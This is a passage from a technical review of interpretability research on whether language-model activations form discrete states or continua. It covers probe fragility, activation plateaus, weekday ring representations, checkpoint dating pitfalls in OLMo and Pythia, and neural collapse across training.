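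For the first set of sentences, the probe's accuracy was already 0.94 at step 4,000 and barely changed afterwards. But accuracy measures only how many activations are on the correct side of the boundary, not how far they are from it. Suppose every activation is on the correct side at a distance m. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate, an activation stays on that side with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise, accuracy is 1.0 for any m above zero. With noise, it falls to 0.6 when σ is about 3.9m, so the noise needed to lower accuracy to 0.6 keeps growing with m even after accuracy without noise has reached its maximum.

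Reblitz-Richardson calls this noise level the critical noise, and calls a layer fragile if the level is low:

σ* = the smallest σ in the test series at which accuracy falls below 0.6

The series runs 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, so the measure is coarse. In the simplified case above, m could more than triple without changing σ*.

Critical noise depends on the overall size of the activations. If all of them double in length, m and σ* also double, though nothing about the concept has changed. Before any correction for size, mean critical noise rose to 18.3 at step 4,000 and fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed the same. The decline disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a common size at each checkpoint, which gave values of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Rescaling also removed most of an apparent difference between layers at step 36,000,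 reducing the ratio of late-layer to early-layer robustness from 7 to about 2.

This doesn't affect the argument about accuracy, but in this run the rescaled measure showed little development after step 4,000. In OLMo 3 7B, unscaled critical noise rose from 2.9 at the start of pretraining to 6.2 at about step 1.4 million. Larger activations could explain that rise too.

A fine-tuning experiment provides the best evidence that fragility can show differences that probe accuracy does not. Reblitz-Richardson took OLMo 2 1B at step 1,000 and briefly trained copies of it on folk tales and fables, on prose by Darwin, or on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong". Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the two kinds of natural text. The 95% interval for the difference between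 the tales and the statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero.

Of the four senses of discreteness, fragility is closest to occupancy, but it isn't the same as any of them. If all activations lie far from the boundary, there is an empty band between the two groups. But these sentences come in opposite pairs with few intermediate cases, so the band may be empty only because the dataset lacks sentences that would fall into it. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity, because the noise goes into the probe and never reaches the model's later layers.

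### When a few directions are enough for the model's predictions

A probe may find information in an activation that the model doesn't use. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) looked for the information that the model's predictions depend on. They studied eight checkpoints from each of seven models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and three models that fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text.

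At six layers of each model, they broke the output of the feed-forward block into directions, using four standard methods of decomposition. The largest number of directions allowed was the candidate budget, between 257 and 1,025 depending on the model. They then gave each direction i a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activation from the weighted directions, and put it back into the model. They chose the weights by minimising

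L(z) + 0.001 · Σᵢ zᵢ

where L measures the damage to whatever the weights are meant to preserve, and the second term penalises every direction kept. They measured the effects on 3,000 separate text sequences, with one prediction from each.

| What the weights had to preserve | Share of the budget kept | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
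| A simple read-out through the output layer | 83.4% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| The final checkpoint's activation, rebuilt from an earlier one | 28.6% | 2.68 | 1.01 |

The figures are medians over the seven models. Preserving predictions took about a tenth as many directions as preserving activations, with a small loss of accuracy. Bernas and colleagues explain the gap with the Fisher information of the output. For a small reconstruction error Δ, the predictions change by about ½ΔᵀGΔ, where G is the output's Fisher matrix carried back to the layer. Errors in directions that have almost no effect on later layers' output therefore barely change the predictions, even when they are relatively large.

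The 6.6% figure may arise partly because a single prediction depends little on the one feed-forward block whose output each test changes. The rest of the residual stream is left unchanged. The reconstruction error was 0.96, only slightly better than the error of 1 that would come from replacing every activation with the average activation. In OLMo-1B, the weights kept 0.6% of the budget, and in 21% of cases no direction kept more than half its strength. Replacing the block's output with its average at each checkpoint would show how much of the 6.6% this explanation accounts for.

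The figure also depends on the penalty. Bernas and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 for every target, although the damage terms have different scales, so the ratio between 6.6% and 73.0% is specific to that setting. The share ranged from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in Pythia-70M.

The experiment by Bernas and colleagues gives no onset dates because they set no threshold for "sufficient". They also fitted new directions at each checkpoint, so they cannot follow a single concept through training. Their earliest checkpoints were at step 1,000 or later, long after the rise in the worked example. Keeping only the selected directions disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less in EuroBERT-210M. This test, like fragility, falls outside the four senses of discreteness. Like sensitivity, it measures a change by its effect on the output, but it does not test for boundaries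 between states.

### What can distort a date

Drifting coordinates remain a problem even after alignment, because a flexible map can make unrelated checkpoints look continuous. Bernas and colleagues fitted a map from each earlier checkpoint's directions to those of the final one. Mapping from the earliest checkpoint disturbed the final model's predictions only about 4% more than mapping from the second-to-last. This could mean that the final structure was largely present from early on, or that most of the match came from the map's flexibility. Fitting the same map to an untrained model would help to distinguish these explanations.

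Step counters often restart when a new stage begins. A mid-training checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B is labeled "step 23,852, 51 billion tokens", but it comes after about 1.9 million steps of pretraining. Plotted by its label, it would appear near the start of training. Plotting by cumulative tokens avoids this problem for pretraining and mid-training. For post-training, giving the stage and the step within it is safer.

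Some checkpoint files do not match their labels. Yahia and colleagues found that the released OLMo 2 13B base model is identical to two other checkpoints, one labelled as 1.9 trillion tokens into pretraining and the other as 34 billion tokens into mid-training. At least two of the three labels must be wrong. Three early checkpoints of the same model, at steps 4,000, 6,000 and 11,000, performed like an untrained network, although their neighbours did not. Researchers who sampled one of these would conclude that a structure had vanished, or date it too late. They can catch duplicates by comparing the files, and checkpoints that perform like an untrained network by comparing each checkpoint's loss with that of its neighbours.

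The learning rate changes throughout training, and a structure may depend on it as well as on the data. In OLMo 2 the rate climbs over the first 2,000 steps and then falls slowly. For the 7B model, Walsh and colleagues cut this schedule short when the rate was about a fifth of its peak, then lowered the rate to zero during mid-training, when the data also changed. Lowering the rate in the same way on ordinary web text would separate the effect of this drop from that of the new data. Ettinger and colleagues ran short mid-training trials of this kind for OLMo 3, with and without the new data, but they compared benchmark scores, not activations.

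A merged checkpoint is not a step in any training run. Walsh and colleagues ran mid-training three times for OLMo 2 7B, with the data in different orders, and averaged the weights. For the 13B and 32B models they averaged four runs. Because a network is not linear, the released model's activations are not the average of the activations in the separate runs. Ettinger and colleagues merged two mid-training runs of OLMo 3 32B, and the result scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the models it came from. Merging could also change the clusters. To separate the effect of mid-training from that of merging, a researcher needs the last checkpoint of each run as well as the merged model.

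Most dates also come from a single training run. Reblitz-Richardson repeated one of his measurements with four random seeds and got onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps, but the seeds changed only how he divided the sentences between training and testing the probe, not the model itself. Yahia and colleagues studied ten versions of Pythia 410M trained from different seeds and found that bias rose early and then levelled off in all ten. The final overall scores on one benchmark were within 4 percentage points of each other, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, a category with 72 sentence pairs, varied by 19 points. A broad trend may hold across runs even if the result for a single concept does not. Repeating Abrahao's measurement on these ten models would show whether the rise between steps 32 and 64 happens at the same point in every run.

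## Perturbation tests on finished models and pretraining checkpoints

A perturbation test measures how much a model's output changes when a researcher alters an activation during a forward pass. The simplest version needs no labels or probe, so researchers don't have to refit anything for each checkpoint and can use the same procedure on untrained and finished networks.

### The interpolation test

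In their interpolation test, Janiak and colleagues replace the last token's activation A in one prompt with A + α(B − A), where B comes from a second prompt, and measure how far the final activation moves. A typical pair of prompts is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". They leave the earlier tokens unchanged and plot the distance for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.

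They divide each curve by its value at α = 1, so it runs from 0 to 1. A path that crosses no boundary gives a straight line with a slope of 1. A path between two plateaus gives two flat stretches separated by a jump. If the jump takes up a tenth of the path, its slope is about 10.

In Qwen2-0.5B, changing "very" to "in" produced two flat stretches with a jump between them. Changing "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" in another sentence gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that "very" and "in" put the activation in different stable regions, while "mist" and "dust" share one. The second conclusion is less secure, because dividing by the distance at α = 1 hides how far the output moved in total, and any smooth function looks straight over a short enough path. The undivided distance would show whether the output barely changes, as it should if the two words share a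 stable region.

A straight path also changes the length of the activation. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, the halfway mixture is only 71% as long as either, and its direction changes about 1.3 times as fast there as on average. Later layers respond mostly to direction because they rescale activations before using them, so this faster change in the middle gives the curve a slight S-shape in any network. The effect is far too small to explain a slope of 10, but several later studies avoid it by rotating the activation at constant length.

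### Growth during pretraining

Janiak and colleagues were the first to track plateaus through training. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and ran the test on pretraining checkpoints of the first-generation OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The median curve was nearly straight in the untrained networks, but its ends flattened and its middle steepened during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1B model than in the 7B model. Larger finished models had sharper jumps in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families.

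A median curve can steepen for several reasons. The model may form new boundaries, so that more pairs cross one, or the existing boundaries may become narrower. The jumps may also start out scattered along the path and then line up, without any single curve getting steeper. To check for this last possibility, Janiak and colleagues found the steepest slope for each pair and took the median, which also rose with training.

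Janiak and colleagues looked at flat slices of activation space to see whether training creates new boundaries or narrows existing ones. Each slice passes through three real activations, and the colour of a point shows which of the three its output most resembles. In OLMo-7B, the slice from the untrained network is a smooth blend of colours. In the slices at 50, 251, 796 and 2,750 billion tokens, patches of solid colour appear and the transitions between them narrow. In a few slices, an existing patch seems to split in two. Training therefore probably both creates boundaries and narrows them, though Janiak and colleagues did not count regions or measure their size.

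These slices date the first boundaries only roughly. The earliest trained checkpoint is at 50 billion tokens, so they cannot show whether the first boundaries appear as early as the rise in between-category share that Abrahao found within the first 134 million tokens of Pythia's training. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more text from that of a changing learning rate.

The boundaries may separate tokens rather than concepts. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs above 10 ended in different tokens. After one layer, an activation still mostly encodes its own token. The growth of plateaus in OLMo may therefore show that the model learned to keep words apart, and the experiment gives little evidence about concepts that many different words can express. When Janiak and colleagues moved the test to the seventh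 layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where context has had more influence, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

Later studies have found plateaus in other finished models, but the evidence that plateaus grow during training still comes mainly from these two OLMo models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, Google's open family. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and in five models from other developers. They rotated activations at constant length and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, because the last one behaves atypically. Either choice, or a difference between versions of Gemma, could explain why the two studies differ on Gemma.

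### Real and artificial activations

Flat stretches around A and B would mean little if every point in activation space had one. *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) compared real activations in GPT-2 small with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated both in random directions and measured how much the predicted token probabilities changed. In their example, the predictions barely changed until a real activation had turned by about 40°, whereas a random vector had no such flat stretch. Heimersheim warned that this might show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

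Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used artificial activations that are much harder to tell from real ones. They drew some from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and made others by shuffling each coordinate among real activations. They then sent a whole circle of activations through a block of layers:

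γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and u is a direction perpendicular to x. How fast the output moves as θ increases shows where the layers compress activation space and where they stretch it.

On this measure, single artificial activations sat on plateaus, or slow regions, just as real ones did. When the circle passed through two real activations, however, they were separated by a fast stretch, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier, while two artificial activations generally shared one slow region. On 128 new pairs, the height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, depending on the model. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one.) The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct,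 OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

This is better evidence for separate states than a plateau around each activation, because it rules out a single large plateau containing all the activations. However, two random activations from web text nearly always belong to different words, so the barrier may again separate words rather than concepts. Finlayson and colleagues tested something closer to a concept, the language of a text, and found separate slow regions for English, Chinese and Greek. English took up a much larger range of angles than the other two.

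### What produces the plateaus

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, based on their own observations and earlier work by others. Experiments on GPT-2 Large support this. Holding the output of every feed-forward block at its average over the path removed the plateaus. Doing the same to the attention blocks changed the curves only slightly, although attention could in principle produce flat stretches because its weights saturate at 0 and 1. A version of the model without layer normalisation, which rescales activations, had almost the same plateaus. The plateaus gradually became flatter and the jump sharper as the number of layers between the altered activation and the measurement increased.

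It is less clear why training would produce blocks that do this. One hypothesis is that they correct errors. Many researchers believe that a model stores more features than an activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. Feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little noise along the others. This noise would accumulate if every layer passed it on. A network that suppresses small deviations and passes on large ones avoids this, and its activations would have plateaus around them.

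This hypothesis predicts that some directions are privileged. A push along one feature should get past the noise threshold sooner than an equally large push divided between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with directions for concepts such as gender, which they obtained by averaging the difference between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each direction they measured the angle by which they could rotate an activation before the output moved by a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted

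(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two directions alone, φ sets the mixture, and α is the angle for that mixture. If p = 2, the mixtures trace an ellipse and neither direction is privileged. If p is larger, mixtures have to go further. Wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B gave p = 2.40, and the concept directions averaged about 2.3 across the models. Random directions, and the directions in which activations vary most, gave about 2.

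The effect is consistent but small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation reduces to sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁. At p = 2.3 the factor is 1.05, so the mixture needs a perturbation 5% larger than either direction alone.

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post offered a simpler explanation that does not need superposition. If a model predicts well and reads information along particular directions, small changes to an activation should not alter its prediction, because the right prediction rarely depends on tiny variations in the text. A large change along one of those directions should alter it. Heimersheim replied that this describes what the model achieves without explaining how it does so.

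The checkpoint experiments cannot decide between these explanations, because predictions improve and plateaus sharpen with both training and model size. The exponent of 2.3 is evidence against a purely linear read-out, which would respond to the squares of the pushes and give p = 2. But almost any threshold in the later layers could raise the exponent, whether or not the network needs to correct errors. We also cannot tell from the plateaus whether real activations avoid the boundaries, because a response can be sharp even when activations are spread evenly across it, as in the logistic example given with the measures of discreteness.

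### The case for a continuous week

The days of the week have become the main test case for whether the space between two values of a concept means anything. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched sparse autoencoders for groups of similar directions. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found a group that arranges the seven days in a circle. They then showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B partly use this circle to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". To test this, they moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

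Engels and colleagues also reported that in ordinary data the days lie at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. To test whether Mistral 7B could fill these gaps, they gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early version lay nearer to Sunday and the late version nearer to Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

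Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, used steering to test the gaps between concepts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with points along the curve. As the point moved from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When the point moved along a straight line between the same two averages, the probability skipped days, and near the midpoint, words that are not days sometimes became more likely than any day.

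Distances along the curve in activation space also matched distances along a similar curve through the model's output probabilities, with a correlation of 0.99. However, this correlation uses only the 21 distances between seven averages, and the curve between those averages is an interpolation, so it doesn't show what lies between them. Any two evenly spaced rings of seven points in the same order would have a correlation of exactly 1. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, describes the activations as seven clusters in a circle.

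### The case for seven separate states

Gupta and colleagues argue that a representation is continuous only if activations between the days occur naturally and affect the model's behaviour in a way that fits an intermediate meaning. They tested this in the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-2 XL, and ran most of the experiments on Llama.

They built the ring as Wurgaft and colleagues had, but from sentences that do not ask for a day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation of the weekday token at layer 2 around the ring in equal increments. The output changed in seven steps, with little change near each day and quick change between days. This difference grew from layer to layer, as it does in the interpolation test.

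They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation, at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. Its overall size shows how sensitive the later layers are to a small change in any direction. The resulting map has seven valleys of low sensitivity, one for each day, which run outwards from near the centre like spokes.

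The valleys are shallow, however. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
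| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Llama and Mistral are several times more sensitive to changes along the ring, from one day towards the next, at points between days than at the days themselves. For changes in other directions, they are only slightly more sensitive between days. GPT-2 XL shows a weak effect along the ring and none in other directions. The sensitivity tests therefore support the view that Llama and Mistral represent days as distinct, but mostly for changes from one day towards another.

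#### Time of day

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and measured how far the activation of the weekday token moved around the ring. Early hours shifted it towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found, but the largest shift was only 6.3°. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, so if positions between them stood for hours, each day would spread over about 51° of the ring, or 26° on either side of the day's centre. Phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, caused shifts of similar size, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

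An intervention showed that the model does not use the small shifts as information about time. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. Llama therefore represents the time of day at the weekday token, but outside the ring.

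#### Uncertainty between days

A point between two days might instead mean that the model is unsure which day it is, as the belief-state account would suggest if the ring represented beliefs about the day. If the model gave Monday and Wednesday equal probability, the point would lie halfway along the straight line between them. That is in Tuesday's direction from the ring's centre, at 62% of the ring's radius.

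Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence, and recorded the activation at the full stop. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. Once the wording favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of them were on that day's spoke. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 ring radii, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Few activations lay midway between the two spokes, although averaging the two groups would have given a point there.

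This is the most informative of their occupancy tests because the full stop is the same token in every sentence, so clusters there cannot come simply from different words at the position being read. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the gaps that time of day was supposed to fill.

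#### Natural text

Researchers can also search ordinary text for activations between days, which could turn up meanings they hadn't thought to test. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used layer 28 activations from about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring, then projected the rest onto it. At first, the result looks like evidence against separate states. The activations for a single day scattered around their average with a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, and the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter were round and bell-shaped, about one activation in six would be closer to a given neighbouring day's average than to its own.

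Much of this scatter is unrelated to the day. To remove it, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, recorded all seven activations, and subtracted their average. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, which on the same assumption would put only about one activation in 350 past the halfway line. If the preceding text moved each day's activation independently, the subtraction would have reduced the scatter only to 0.60. The preceding text evidently moves all seven activations together and leaves their arrangement almost unchanged.

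Real activations fall between the days in the plane of the ring, so there is no gap by the occupancy test. Measured relative to the other days in the same context, however, the activations form seven clusters. This second measure is more relevant if later layers compensate for the shift caused by context, which the experiment did not test. Gupta and colleagues also read these activations at the weekday token, so the clusters may partly reflect the seven different words. Using phrases such as "the day after Monday" and reading the activations at a shared final token would avoid this problem.

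### Smooth steering and late layers

Wurgaft and colleagues observed smooth steering and Gupta and colleagues found steps, but the results are compatible because the two groups changed different activations. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer. The few layers after that translate the activation fairly directly into probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the same arithmetic questions, moving the weekday token's activation at layer 2 produced steps, while moving the activation at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

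The effect of steering depends on the token position as well as the layer. Steering the weekday token gave the correct answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onwards. Steering the answer position never worked until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. Between those layers, the model moves the relevant information from one token to the other. A late activation at the answer position is close to a list of probabilities for the seven names, which can be divided in any proportion, so it could vary smoothly even if the model had seven separate states earlier on.

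Step-like changes in the output after a change at layer 2 show how the following 26 layers process the activation. They are evidence of where real activations lie only if low sensitivity is specific to those places, but the artificial activations of Finlayson and colleagues also had low sensitivity. The argument for gaps therefore depends mostly on the uncertainty and natural-text results. Both used activations from layer 28, so there is little direct evidence of where real activations lie at layer 2, where the sensitivity map was made.

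### Names, tokens and concepts that really are continuous

The vocabulary has a separate token for each weekday, which might create seven peaks in the output regardless of how the model represents the days internally. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing sentences after which a weekday is an unlikely next word. The seven names received 2% of the probability after these sentences, compared with 74% after the arithmetic questions. They also removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. This made the overall change in the output much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' vectors were. The weekday names therefore strengthen the pattern but do not fully explain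 it.

A more basic limit is that weekdays are themselves discrete. There are seven of them, and text nearly always names one, so a model that learned seven states would represent the concept correctly. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a partial comparison. It reports that steering a language model along fitted curves for colour and temperature, in tasks such as naming a colour from its numerical code, changed the outputs smoothly and predictably.

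Weekday steering at layer 28 was also smooth, so this comparison is informative only if the layers match. A useful experiment would be to apply the layer-2 sensitivity map and the natural-text test to temperature. If plateaus also appeared around "warm" and "hot", they would probably reflect the words rather than the concept's structure. If sensitivity were even along the temperature curve but uneven around the week, it would reflect the structure of each concept.

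### Dating the seven states

All three models in the weekday study were base models at their final checkpoint, so the seven states in Llama and Mistral existed before any post-training. The study does not show when the states formed, or whether they came from pretraining or from any mid-training.

Repeating the test on saved checkpoints could show when the ring and the separate states each form. Before each measurement, Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest route through the seven weekday averages follows calendar order. The first checkpoint to pass that check would date the ring, and the first with seven clear valleys in the sensitivity map would date the separate states. Theory predicts that the ring forms first, early in pretraining. If the valleys appeared before the ring or at the same time, the predicted order would be wrong for weekdays.

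## Clusters and variance across pretraining

If a language model's activations formed a tight cluster for each category, nearly all the variance would lie between categories. Image classifiers come close to this at the end of training, a phenomenon called neural collapse. Several groups have looked for neural collapse in language models, and their studies provide much of the evidence on how clusters change across training checkpoints.

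### Neural collapse, and why language is a harder case

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven standard datasets. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer, four things happened together:

- The activations of each class shrank towards their average.
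- The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two approached −1/(C − 1).
- The output vector for each class lined up with the class average.
- The network came to choose the class whose average was nearest.

A fully collapsed network would be as discrete as possible in two of the four senses. The share of variance between classes would be 1, and the space between the class averages would be empty. Collapse also removes all information about which classes resemble each other, so the average for cats is as far from the average for dogs as from the average for lorries.

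Next-token prediction is also a kind of classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. But Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that it violates every condition under which collapse normally occurs. They trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories that contains 29,233 different tokens. For the average activations of that many classes to be equally far apart, the activations would need at least 29,232 dimensions, and their widest model had 1,024. The classes also vary greatly in size, with a mean of 16,000 examples and a standard deviation of over 32,000. And developers rarely train on the same text more than a few times, so the model never gets close to zero error.

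The remaining condition is that similar inputs belong to the same class, and language violates this condition more fundamentally than the others. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The activation after "time" is the same whichever token comes next. One point therefore belongs to the comma's class and to the classes of other tokens, so these classes cannot shrink to separate points, however long training lasts.

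### The claim that collapse grows with size and training

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, varying their width, depth and number of passes over the data. Collapse was never complete, but wider and longer-trained models came closer to it on several measures, and these models also predicted new text better. For two tokens c and c′, with average activations μ and variances σ², the measure of spread was

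[(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)] × 1/‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²

The first factor, the spread within classes relative to the distance between them, doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, but the second factor does. Doubling the length of every activation therefore cuts the measure to a quarter. Wu and Papyan report that the class averages grew longer with width and training, so their measure would have fallen even if the first factor had stayed the same. If each coordinate keeps its typical size, going from 64 dimensions to 1,024 lowers the measure sixteenfold.

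Abrahao found the same flaw in an earlier version of his own work, which had reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. He attributes a factor of 64 to the difference in width, which assumes that distances grow in proportion to width. If coordinates keep their size, the factor is only 8. Either way, the trend disappeared when he dropped the extra factor, and larger models had, if anything, slightly more spread.

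Another apparent sign of collapse turned out to be automatic. Subtract the overall average from K category averages, and the resulting vectors v₁ to v_K add up to zero. Therefore

0 = ‖Σₖ vₖ‖² = Σₖ ‖vₖ‖² + Σ_{j≠k} vⱼ · vₖ

If the K vectors are equally long, their average cosine must be −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For example, four vectors have an average cosine of −1/3 both when they are spread as evenly as possible and when they form two coinciding pairs that point in opposite directions. Abrahao earlier treated an average near −1/(K − 1) as evidence of collapse but has withdrawn the claim. The variation among the cosines is more informative. It rose with model size in Wu and Papyan's experiments, whereas collapse would make it fall.

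One of their results holds despite both objections. In larger and longer-trained models, the token the model ranked first was more often the one with the nearest class average, and this does not depend on the overall size of the activations. In 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, this agreement accounted for 49% of the differences in validation loss. The original claim about nearest averages holds, at least in small models trained on simple stories, but the evidence that classes become tighter is weak.

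### Where the variance lies in finished models

Abrahao's three-part split avoids the problem of scale because each part is a fraction of the total. He ran text from Wikipedia through 14 models and recorded activations at the layer before the last. He kept the roughly 500 tokens that came next at least 50 times, and had a clustering algorithm group them into ten categories according to their average activations. In full, the split is

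total = Σ_c n_c σ_c² + Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − m_k(c)‖² + Σₖ Nₖ ‖mₖ − μ‖²

where n_c is the number of activations followed by token c, σ_c² is their variance, μ_c is their average, and m_k(c) is the average of the category that contains c. The first term measures how much activations differ between contexts that precede the same token. The three terms correspond, in order, to the columns of the table.

| Model | Within a token | Between tokens of one category | Between categories |
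|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

GPT-2 XL is the outlier, and Abrahao regards it as degenerate because its category averages lie almost on a line. The other 13 models have between-category shares of 4 to 12%, with no consistent trend by size. All the models are far from collapse by this measure. Using about 25,000 tokens instead of 500 barely changed the shares.

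Like unrelated directions, unpredictable text can lower the between-category share even when activations form clear clusters. Abrahao sorts activations by the actual next token, which is not in the model's input when it computes them. Suppose activations form two tight clusters at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and fall in the +1 cluster when the model predicts a noun and the −1 cluster when it predicts a verb. If the predictions are right 80% of the time, the activations that precede actual nouns average 0.6 and those that precede verbs average −0.6. The between-category share is then 0.36/1.04, or 0.35, compared with 0.96 if the predictions were always right, although the gap between the clusters is equally empty in both cases.

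Abrahao also split the training loss into two parts. A token's probability is the probability of its category times the probability of the token given that category, so −log p is the sum of a term for each. With ten categories, 59 to 64% of the loss in four models came from distinguishing between tokens in the same category.

### The information floor

Abrahao argues that variance within categories is necessary and that longer training would not remove it. His proof covers a category with two tokens, such as "is" and "are". If one of them comes next, the model gives "is" the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−u·h)), up to a constant in the exponent, where h is the activation and u is the difference between the two output vectors. Let q̄ be the average of q over contexts, I the information that the context gives about the choice, R the length of u, and D the variance of the category's activations.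 Then

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof goes through three inequalities:

1. If context gives information about the choice, q has to differ between contexts, and its variance is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I.
2. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the variance of u·h must be at least 16 times the variance of q.
3. Because u has length R, the variance of u·h is at most R² times the variance of the activations.

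For example, suppose "is" and "are" occur equally often, and the context always favours one of them 99% to 1%. The context then gives 0.64 nats of information (nats are the unit for natural logarithms) about which word comes next, and the floor is 2.5/R². The log-odds are always +4.6 or −4.6, so the actual variance along u is 21/R², about eight times the floor. Across 286 token pairs from four real models, the median ratio of variance to floor was 21.

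In this example the activations can form two tight clusters, one for each verb form. The category would not have collapsed, but the representation would be fully discrete at a finer level. The floor therefore rules out collapse to a single point but allows either clusters or a continuum within the category. The floor also falls as the output vectors get longer, so a model could reduce the spread by lengthening them.

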